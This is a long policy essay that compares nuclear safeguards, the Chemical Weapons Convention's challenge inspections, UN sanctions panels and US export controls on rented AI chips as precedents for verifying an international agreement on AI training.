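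The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can ask at short notice to see any building on a nuclear site. They can also visit undeclared places to resolve an inconsistency or check for secret nuclear activity. The IAEA calls this complementary access, and it falls between a routine visit and a special inspection. Inspectors still need a reason, but the state has agreed to the procedure in advance and does not have to negotiate each request from scratch. The protocol also provides for environmental sampling across a wide area, but the agency cannot seek access for it until the Board of Governors has approved the method and procedures.

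The protocol allows the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, which the agency calls the broader conclusion. Without the protocol, it reports only that the state's declared material remains in peaceful use. The protocol gives inspectors better tools, but reaching the broader conclusion can still take years. The agency reached it for 75 of the 137 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in 2024, according to figures reproduced by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. For another 61, it had found no sign of diversion but was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

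In return for the greater openness, states can get fewer routine checks at some facilities. The agency can reduce these checks once it has reached the broader conclusion, because it then has less reason to worry about secret plants that could process diverted material. The same trade could appeal to AI companies if providing extra information about their chip purchases and construction plans led to fewer visits. But it would be safe only if inspectors could be reasonably confident of finding hidden data centers.

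### The US-Saudi agreement

A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia shows how a state that declines the Additional Protocol can avoid inspection terms it objects to. The two governments signed the deal in July 2026 with a separate safeguards agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but CNN reported that it had long resisted the Additional Protocol because inspectors could, in theory, ask to enter Mecca or royal palaces. A U.S. official told CNN that the new text resembles the protocol without the parts that Riyadh objected to.

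The remaining terms are quite demanding at the places they cover. Saudi Arabia would give the IAEA a list of "covered sites" where it carries out nuclear work under the deal, describe each building, and update the information every year. It would also submit a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. Inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there.

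The right to go anywhere on a site is probably a bigger improvement than the notice period, which attracted attention. Routine inspectors normally see only agreed points, but a standard agreement already lets the IAEA inspect the most sensitive declared facilities with 24 hours' notice, and some with none.

However, the new rights apply only at covered sites. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reported that the text allows snap inspections only at declared sites, whereas the protocol would also allow them at undeclared ones. The deal requires any enrichment or similar work done under it to take place at a covered site. These terms help if Saudi Arabia misuses a plant it built with American help, but they help much less if it builds a plant separately and does not report it.

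The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal's terms, cites media reports of a Saudi facility, built in cooperation with China, for processing uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Saudi Arabia denies the reports, and the association says there is no evidence that the country has broken its treaty obligations. Ordinary safeguards procedures do not cover material in mining and ore processing, but the Additional Protocol requires a state to report its mines and concentration plants. Without the protocol, an agency with doubts about such a site could ask questions or seek a special inspection, but it would have no prearranged right to go and check.

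In November 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the arrangement "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access. He also said Saudi Arabia had agreed to further voluntary measures, according to Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA*. Diplomats told Reuters that the Board of Governors later approved the text, though US lawmakers had yet to approve the deal as a whole. Grossi may well be right that short-notice visits are better than ordinary safeguards alone. He was also running for UN secretary-general at the time and could not win if the United States opposed him.

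For AI, the equivalent would be an agreement that let inspectors into any registered data center within hours but gave them no right to visit an unregistered warehouse with a suspiciously large power connection. A government could then comply with every inspection and still train a model there.

### The five nuclear-weapon states

Saudi Arabia is still under far stricter obligations than the United States. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. It requires none of them to accept comprehensive safeguards. Each has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the government lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect.

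In these countries, the agency therefore tries only to detect whether anyone has withdrawn nuclear material from safeguards at the selected facilities in a way the agreement does not allow. It does not try to establish that the country has no undeclared material or activities. The agreements let governments withdraw material from safeguards under certain conditions, so for 2024 the IAEA concluded that material at the selected facilities had remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

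According to JAEA's figures, the IAEA selected ten facilities across all five countries, out of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where it worked that year. The five have versions of the Additional Protocol for their civil nuclear programs, but these do not turn a voluntary offer into full safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspections only of specified facilities and materials. The IAEA's full system thus applies almost entirely to states without nuclear weapons.

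The five are exempt because the NPT allows them to keep nuclear weapons, and there is little sense in searching their territory for material that they may legally put in a bomb. An AI agreement that limited American and Chinese training runs would give inspectors violations to look for in both countries. The nuclear exemption therefore does not prove that the United States and China would refuse full inspection. But neither has ever accepted it from the IAEA, and the agency's long record of routine access comes mostly from countries with much less power to refuse.

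## The case for inspection on demand: the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, and gives each of them the same rights against the others, whereas the NPT exempts five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article IX, as set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members have the right to a challenge inspection, even at undeclared sites and without the host's consent. An AI agreement with such a clause would allow inspectors into unregistered warehouses that terms like Saudi Arabia's would miss.

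### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Inspections under the Convention have also taken place in the two countries with the most chemical weapons to destroy. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) put the total for all members at 72,304.34 tonnes, so these two countries accounted for more than 90%.

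Article IV of the treaty requires on-site inspections and monitoring instruments wherever a member stores or destroys chemical weapons. The United States and Russia therefore admitted international inspectors to military sites for about two decades. Both countries missed April 2012, the latest deadline the treaty allowed, the United States by 11 years. But the inspectors stayed, and both countries finished destroying their declared stockpiles.

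The chemical weapons treaty is probably the best evidence that great powers will accept intrusive inspection at home, but it covers weapons they no longer wanted. Even VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the American stockpile obsolete. The United States and China would be much more reluctant to open data centers they regard as essential to their economies and armed forces.

The OPCW's total also covers only what members declared. Inquirer News' *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Syria used chemical weapons after it had joined the treaty and declared a program.

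### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, while companies make many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for ordinary products. Each government declares the relevant plants every year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers what plants did in earlier years and what they expected to do in 2026. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites to check the declarations, according to an OPCW background paper in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The inspectors can send samples to outside laboratories, which must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests.

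Thresholds keep the system manageable. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year has to be declared, but only sites that make more than 200 tonnes are subject to routine inspections. An AI agreement could similarly require declarations above one amount of compute and inspections above a higher one.

Commercial chemical plants are a closer precedent for data centers than nuclear reactors are. Governments own many reactors and license the rest closely, and few other businesses handle plutonium or enriched uranium. A chemical plant usually belongs to a private company that makes legal products and wants to keep its methods from competitors, but some of its equipment and ingredients could also be used to make weapons. Most of what data centers do is also legitimate, and inspectors would have to look for a prohibited use of ordinary equipment.

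The Convention binds governments, so each member also needs its own law to make private companies cooperate. In the United States, a 1998 act lets the government require chemical companies to file declarations and admit inspectors, as the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain. Australia's law provides for warrants, agreements for individual facilities and rules for protecting secrets (Australian Government, 1994). Data center owners would probably raise many of the same objections as chemical companies, and these laws would give lawmakers tested answers to some of them.

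The Convention's trade rules could be useful too. Members must not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and must get an end-use certificate before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries. Companies in a country that stays out therefore lose business. By 2023 only four countries had not joined, though trade was surely just one of the reasons the others did. A similar rule for AI chips could give governments a strong incentive to accept inspection.

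The comparison with chemical plants has limits because a data center operator may rent chips to customers without knowing what they compute, whereas a chemical company knows what it is making. A data center can also switch from a permitted task to a prohibited one by loading different software, while converting a chemical plant takes physical work.

### The clock of a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on routine visits for declared plants and challenge inspections for everything else. Part X of its Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for challenge inspections in hours.

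A government sends its request for an inspection to the OPCW's Executive Council and director-general at the same time. It names the country to be inspected, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site, and describes the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until the director-general has to pass it to the country being inspected. The director-general picks the inspectors, who cannot be nationals of either country.

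The council can use its three-quarters vote to stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. Preparations continue while the council deliberates, so the inspection goes ahead if the council deadlocks, whereas a deadlock in a sanctions committee blocks action.

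| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Council votes to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
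| Host brings the team to the perimeter | 36 hours after the team reaches the point of entry (24 hours for declared facilities) |
| Negotiations at the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team gets there |
| Host lets the team inside | 108 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours at most, unless the host agrees to more |

The perimeter is the boundary around the area under inspection. A host that objects to the perimeter the accuser requested can propose a different one, but the alternative must contain all of the original area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the host's version becomes final. The host must still give access within the requested perimeter, so disputing it can delay the inspectors but cannot keep them out of the site.

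While the inspectors wait to enter, they can photograph and log traffic at the exits, inspect departing vehicles under rules that protect the host's secrets, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 meters wide around the site. They cannot search people who leave or their private cars.

A host that used every hour would have five days between learning the location and giving inspectors access (12 + 108 = 120 hours). That delay may be acceptable for chemical weapons, since production equipment is bulky and chemicals can leave residues. It would also be hard to truck thousands of AI chips past inspectors at the gate. But an operator could stop a training run in minutes, and an employee could carry out the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a pocket-sized drive. An AI agreement would need either much faster entry or records that the operator could not erase.

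### Managed access, room by room

Managed access is the set of rules that lets a host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Suppose inspectors come to a drug company's building because another government suspects the company of making nerve agent there. The Verification Annex allows every measure in this example.

In the front office, staff put away confidential papers before the inspectors enter. In the control room, they log off the computers and turn off the displays. In the production hall, they have covered a vessel of the company's own design with a sheet. When the inspectors ask what is underneath, the host lifts one side to show them. The inspectors also wipe a valve for a sample. The host can insist that the analysis show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which keeps the drug recipe secret.

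The basement has 40 similar storerooms, and the host lets the inspectors choose any eight. If four of the rooms held prohibited material, eight rooms chosen at random would include at least one of them about 61% of the time. The last room contains military electronics. One inspector looks in from the doorway while the others wait down the hall.

The host must allow as much access as it can, although it may take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches. When it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. In their final report, the inspectors assess how much access they got. If the host covered every object in the building, the inspection would not prove whether it had violated the treaty.

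The restricted chemical test is the most promising of these measures for AI. If engineers could build an equivalent instrument that both sides trusted, it would show whether a training run had exceeded a limit without revealing anything else about the model. Other measures would work poorly in a data center. For example, the annex allows a host to cover its computers and log them off, but those are what inspectors would need to examine.

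### Why nobody has asked for one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that there had been none since the Convention took effect in 1997. No member had requested the related procedure for investigating alleged use either.

This still appears to be true in late November 2026, despite new accusations during the year. In July the United States repeated its claim that Sudan had used chemical weapons and called on Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access". *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) described new sanctions but no request for a challenge inspection. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called Russia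 the gravest threat to the Convention. In November Britain asked the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

Some governments have used a milder procedure, a request for clarification. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia, which had ten days to answer. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records that Russia replied in eight. France followed up with a letter in May, which the council's chair sent to members in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The Convention lets a dissatisfied government ask for further clarification, a group of experts and a special session of the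 council, all without an on-site inspection.

Supporters of the challenge inspection can argue that it works by deterrence. A government that knows inspectors could come to any building may decide not to set up a secret plant, so nobody needs to request an inspection. That is plausible for factories, though nobody can measure it. But deterrence does not explain why the British and US governments have not demanded an inspection over their accusations about Russia and Sudan. They believe that these governments have already used chemical weapons, so from their point of view deterrence has failed.

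An accuser might also fear finding nothing. The host gets days of warning, and a clean report would help a guilty government claim innocence. The Executive Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if so, considers making it pay part of the cost. This explanation fits the recent accusations fairly well, because most of them concern battlefields and poisonings, where the best evidence may not be inside any one building.

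A country accused of violating the Convention could retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. The United States, Russia and Britain all have military sites that they would not want foreign inspectors to visit, and Cuba has already accused the United States of breaching the Convention at Guantanamo Bay. Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why the great powers have not requested inspections. It is a weaker explanation for countries with few military secrets, which have not requested any either, although they may worry about losing trade or aid.

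A request could also expose intelligence sources. The accuser has to share the information behind its suspicion and, if possible, give the site's coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 meters). The host might work out what a satellite had photographed or who had informed on it. But in Sudan's case, France 24 had published strong evidence of chlorine use in November 2025, so an accuser could have relied partly on public material.

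Governments have also had other options. The OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among other places, and a country that thinks it is the victim has strong reason to invite inspectors. In 2018 a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

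Governments seldom explain why they did not do something, so the record does not establish which motive mattered most. Fear of an inconclusive search and fear of retaliation seem the most convincing explanations, since both could deter even an accuser with good public evidence. Both fears would probably be stronger for AI, because the United States and China each have many sensitive data centers and digital evidence is easier to destroy than a chemical plant.

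It is also uncertain how well a challenge inspection would work if a member requested one. As of May 2025, 51 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had no record on file of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which weakens the claim that the same rule applies to everyone. The OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The director-general asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

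The drafters of an AI agreement could make the right to demand an inspection easier to use by not requiring an accusation. Each side might get a fixed number of short-notice visits a year to places of its choice, including undeclared ones, without having to give a reason. Visits would then be normal, and neither side would be embarrassed if one found nothing.

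## The case for coalitions and national means

Some critics of UN monitoring would leave the work to willing governments, acting alone or as a group. One of them, Eric Penton-Voak, coordinated the UN panel of experts on North Korea for two years, until April 2023. After the Russian veto, he argued in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that people outside the UN system could monitor UN sanctions better than people inside it.

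His first complaint was that nobody at the UN acted on the panel's work. He wrote that the sanctions committee still approved humanitarian exemptions efficiently, but had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any of the panel's recommendations for implementing the sanctions. Its members just repeated their governments' positions in the Security Council.

He also thought the panel itself had stopped working properly. Its experts all had to agree before they could publish, so Russian and Chinese experts could keep investigations out of the reports or weaken the analysis. A government with a sympathetic expert on the panel therefore did not need to press for changes from outside. The experts' contracts required impartiality, but according to Penton-Voak the UN Secretariat did nothing to enforce it. He also complained of obsolete computers and of colleagues who were diplomats and former officials,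 not trained investigators.

The veto inside the panel also deprived it of information. Governments had been giving the panel intelligence with the sensitive details removed, which the experts used as a starting point and corroborated before publication. When Russian and Chinese experts objected to the best of this material, the panel could not use it, and governments began to share less.

### A panel without the UN

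Penton-Voak wanted a multinational team of skilled investigators from any country. Their contracts would commit them to independence, and they would probably stand aside from cases that involved their own governments. They would need good databases, satellite images and software, which are expensive. Governments would have to trust the team with intelligence, which the team would have to corroborate independently. The team would publish regular reports, with short ones as incidents happened, and republish useful work by journalists and think tanks with its own commentary.

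A coalition that monitored AI chips would also need lawyers. UN status largely protected the panel from lawsuits by the companies it named, and Penton-Voak expected sanctions evaders to try to tie up a body outside the UN in commercial courts. The coalition might face richer opponents, since some cloud companies and chip distributors could afford years of litigation.

Two of his conditions are hard to satisfy together. Governments share intelligence most readily with people from allied countries, but other countries will see a team of allies as biased. Asking investigators to sit out cases about their own countries would only partly help, because the allied governments may all want the same result.

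The main objection to the proposal is that the new body would lack the UN's legitimacy. Penton-Voak conceded that nobody would be obliged to help it and that those it named would question its independence. He suggested placing it within an international organization, and he expected accurate reports to build its reputation fairly quickly. He noted that Russia had accused even the UN panel of bias.

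Aaron Arnold, another former panel member, accepted in an interview excerpted in RUSI's *US calls for China to help monitor sanctions on North Korea* (2024) that an outside body's reports might have less political legitimacy, but said banks would "certainly make use of them". Penton-Voak had seen something similar at the UN, where banks and insurers used the panel's details of companies, ships and accounts to act against sanctions evaders while the committee did nothing.

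Arnold is probably right about banks. Their compliance staff want to know whether a customer is a front company, and a well-documented answer is useful whoever supplies it. But both men were defending their own work, and Penton-Voak acknowledged that the commercial responses were largely unseen. Other governments are harder to persuade. Penton-Voak thought that most UN members had no other way to understand their detailed duties under the sanctions, and that many had improved their customs checks because of the panel. Officials in a country that tries to stay neutral might hesitate to act on a report from the United States and its allies.

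Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, put part of this idea into practice in October 2024 when they formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to report on breaches of sanctions on North Korea. Russia and China do not belong to it and cannot veto its work. But its members are governments with a shared policy toward North Korea, so it is easier to dismiss as partial than the independent investigators Penton-Voak had in mind.

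He also admitted that monitoring is of little use unless someone enforces the rules, no matter who does the monitoring. No coalition could make Russia or China enforce sanctions on North Korea. With AI chips, the United States is in a stronger position because it can cut off the supply.

### How the United States monitors AI chips

The United States, which has rejected a global AI body, monitors chips mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Until November 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated.

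BIS can attach conditions to a license. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The Federal Register text (2026) requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount that goes to customers in the United States.

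Once the chips are abroad, American officials can make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. These checks are the closest thing in the national system to an inspection, and they need the host government's cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains that the United States may tighten exports to companies whose governments prevent the checks. The threat of losing chips therefore helps American officials gain access, as a treaty right of entry does for IAEA inspectors. Staffing also limits the checks, because BIS posts only a few export control officers abroad and most of them cover several countries.

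BIS can also punish companies, which no panel of experts can do. In July 2025 it imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design tools. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had sold to a blacklisted Chinese military university under another name, the "Central South CAD Center". Some of the hardware was on the university's campus. But BIS was slow. The violations took place between 2015 and 2020, so the penalty came at least five years after most of them.

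Location verification would let an exporter check on chips without sending anyone. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away (5 milliseconds in each direction). A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because an indirect cable route or a busy network also causes delay. In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Such checks would help against smuggling, but they would not reveal who was using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

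### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had been renting chips in this way for several years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how they rented time on chips they could not lawfully buy, while data centers in Southeast Asia expanded to serve them. BIS published a new rule against this practice on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to the agency's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it.

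The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when a seller knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that serves companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The seller needs a license if the data center provides these companies with "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", according to the rule as quoted in National Law Review.

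TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. By National Law Review's count, 758 H100s would cross the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity a data center provides to all the covered companies and counts separate sites as one if they share their work.

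The threshold limits how much computing power these companies can rent at one time, but not how long they can use it. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company just below the threshold could do twice as much by renting for twice as long. An AI agreement that limited the total FLOP in a training run would therefore need records of use as well as a count of chips.

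National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) set out the other main terms.

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New chips for a data center above the threshold | License, which BIS considers case by case |
| Chips already abroad, if a data center starts to use them for covered companies above the threshold | BIS authorization for the new use |
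| Data center that already provides a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies | License within 90 days of 19 November 2026 to continue |
| Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier files monthly reports |
| Compute used only to rank or suggest products and content | No license under section 744.24, but the supplier must report the arrangement |

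The monthly reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance (TPP). The rule also covers indirect service. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a data center whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company.

BIS relies on sellers to collect most of this information. A seller must obtain details of the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data center that ignores its chip supplier could therefore lose its supply, whereas companies and governments that ignored the North Korea panel's letters usually faced no consequences.

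This is an advantage over a panel, but the rule has gaps. It does not cover compute that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because those chips have not left the country. Several unconnected data centers could also each stay below the threshold and handle many smaller jobs, though they could not pool their chips for one large training run without becoming linked sites.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over such rentals. A court might decide that BIS cannot impose the whole rule unless the bill becomes law.

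Pressure from Washington may lead other governments to monitor data centers themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and could restrict imports from them. According to the same article, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, its records could contain information missing from sellers' paperwork.

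### What the monitored state gets in return

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the state-run Global Times (2026). China has little reason to accept BIS's findings. BIS issues the rules, interprets them, investigates companies and negotiates the penalties. American courts and Congress can restrain BIS, but the Chinese government has no seat on any board that reviews BIS's work.

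BIS can also change its interpretation of an old rule. Along with the new controls, it announced that a restriction from 2023 had always covered chips for a foreign data center if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. Many companies had understood the rule differently. Holland & Knight reports that BIS told companies that had violated it to disclose the violation voluntarily. An international inspectorate could also stretch its mandate, but its members could challenge this in the governing board.

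Political favor can influence who gets an exception. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a license. It linked the decision to an agreement under which the Emirates promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS may have had good security reasons for trusting these buyers, but no outside body checked those reasons.

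The system also gives China no information about American AI, even though it requires suppliers to report to Washington on their Chinese customers. If an agreement limited both countries, these controls could help the American government check some Chinese companies, but they would not help China check American ones. They would also miss a model that a Chinese company trained in China on Chinese chips.

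Countries can agree to monitor each other by national means. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and other national means, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. This suited large missile installations, which satellites could see and count. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Determining that would take technical checks inside the building.

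A government can also trade its controls away. In September 2025 BIS extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, to stop blacklisted firms from buying through subsidiaries. Within six weeks it suspended the change for a year, in exchange for China suspending its own controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (PRIA, *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*). The trade truce between the United States and China runs until the same day (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China could ask to include the rule on rented chips in the next bargain.

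## What inspectors find that outsiders miss, and the reverse

BIS tracks AI chips mostly through sellers' paperwork, while the IAEA and the OPCW send inspectors into facilities. If on-site inspections added little to detection, an AI agreement could omit the clause requiring them, which governments would resist most. Four nuclear cases offer some evidence of how much inspections add: Iraq before and just after the 1991 Gulf War, North Korea in 1992, Iran in 2002 and 2003, and Iraq just before the 2003 invasion.

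### Iraq before 1991

IAEA inspectors used to visit Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). These declared facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret nuclear work in other buildings at the center, and the program went undetected for a decade, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004). Thorne and Baute both worked on Iraq for the agency.

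After the war, Security Council resolution 687 opened all of Iraq to inspectors. The first team, 35 people who arrived in May 1991, quickly located most of the nuclear material that Iraq had already declared, but found no proof of a secret program. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and someone had since stripped the buildings, burned records and scattered debris to hide what had gone on there. Iraq said it made transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

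Outside information then helped explain what they had seen. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the team had left. The discs turned out to be giant magnets for calutrons, machines that use them to separate isotopes. Intelligence also surfaced about a program to enrich uranium with calutrons. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb program, and veterans of that work studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

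The second team went looking for the enrichment equipment. Iraq kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first team arrived, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

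Tips from intelligence agencies continued to matter, but they were not always right. In September 1991 a tip led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad that held documents on bomb design. Iraq kept the team in a parking lot for several days, trying to get the papers back. In February 1992 inspectors went to a site that supposedly contained an underground reactor and found no evidence of nuclear activity.

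Inspectors with unlimited access did not uncover everything quickly, either. They had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the country's weapons programs, left in August 1995. To pre-empt what he might reveal, Iraq then volunteered details of an attempt to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

The IAEA handled the nuclear work, while UNSCOM dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Security Council created UNSCOM, as it does expert panels, but UNSCOM could choose sites and enter them. It had to assemble its teams from scratch. The IAEA's first inspectors had all worked together before, but Thorne recalled that UNSCOM's missile and chemical teams needed more time to train and organize before starting.

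Iraq's defeat made this access possible, as did agreement among the Council's permanent members. Between April and October 1991 the Council adopted four resolutions on the nuclear inspections, and a single veto could have stopped any of them. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors when it could. It made its July declaration only when the evidence was overwhelming and pressure for tougher sanctions was growing.

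Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A year later, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had the same kind of mandate. UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq for almost three years, according to a statement by its head, Hans Blix, reproduced in Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003). Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after the Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Iraq, which had admitted UNSCOM after a military defeat, admitted UNMOVIC while the United States was threatening to invade.

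### North Korea's plutonium

Before inspectors arrived in North Korea, American satellite intelligence had identified a building there as a plant for separating plutonium, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In May 1992 North Korea declared the plant to the IAEA as a "Radiochemical Laboratory". According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the country showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated there, in a single run in 1990.

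Inspectors could test that claim with samples but not with satellite images. A separation plant dissolves used reactor fuel and divides it into plutonium and radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in both depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same run should match. By July 1992 the inspectors had found that North Korea's did not. The mismatch suggested that the country had separated plutonium in several runs, and that it had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown them. Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, compared the two samples to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

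But the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, as in a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, enough for a bomb. The waste was a better clue to the amount. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. A country that had made much more plutonium than it admitted would need a large place to store the waste.

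Satellite pictures revealed more than a site visit did at Yongbyon. In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited a suspicious building there. Their hosts told them it had one story, and the officials saw military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second apparent waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

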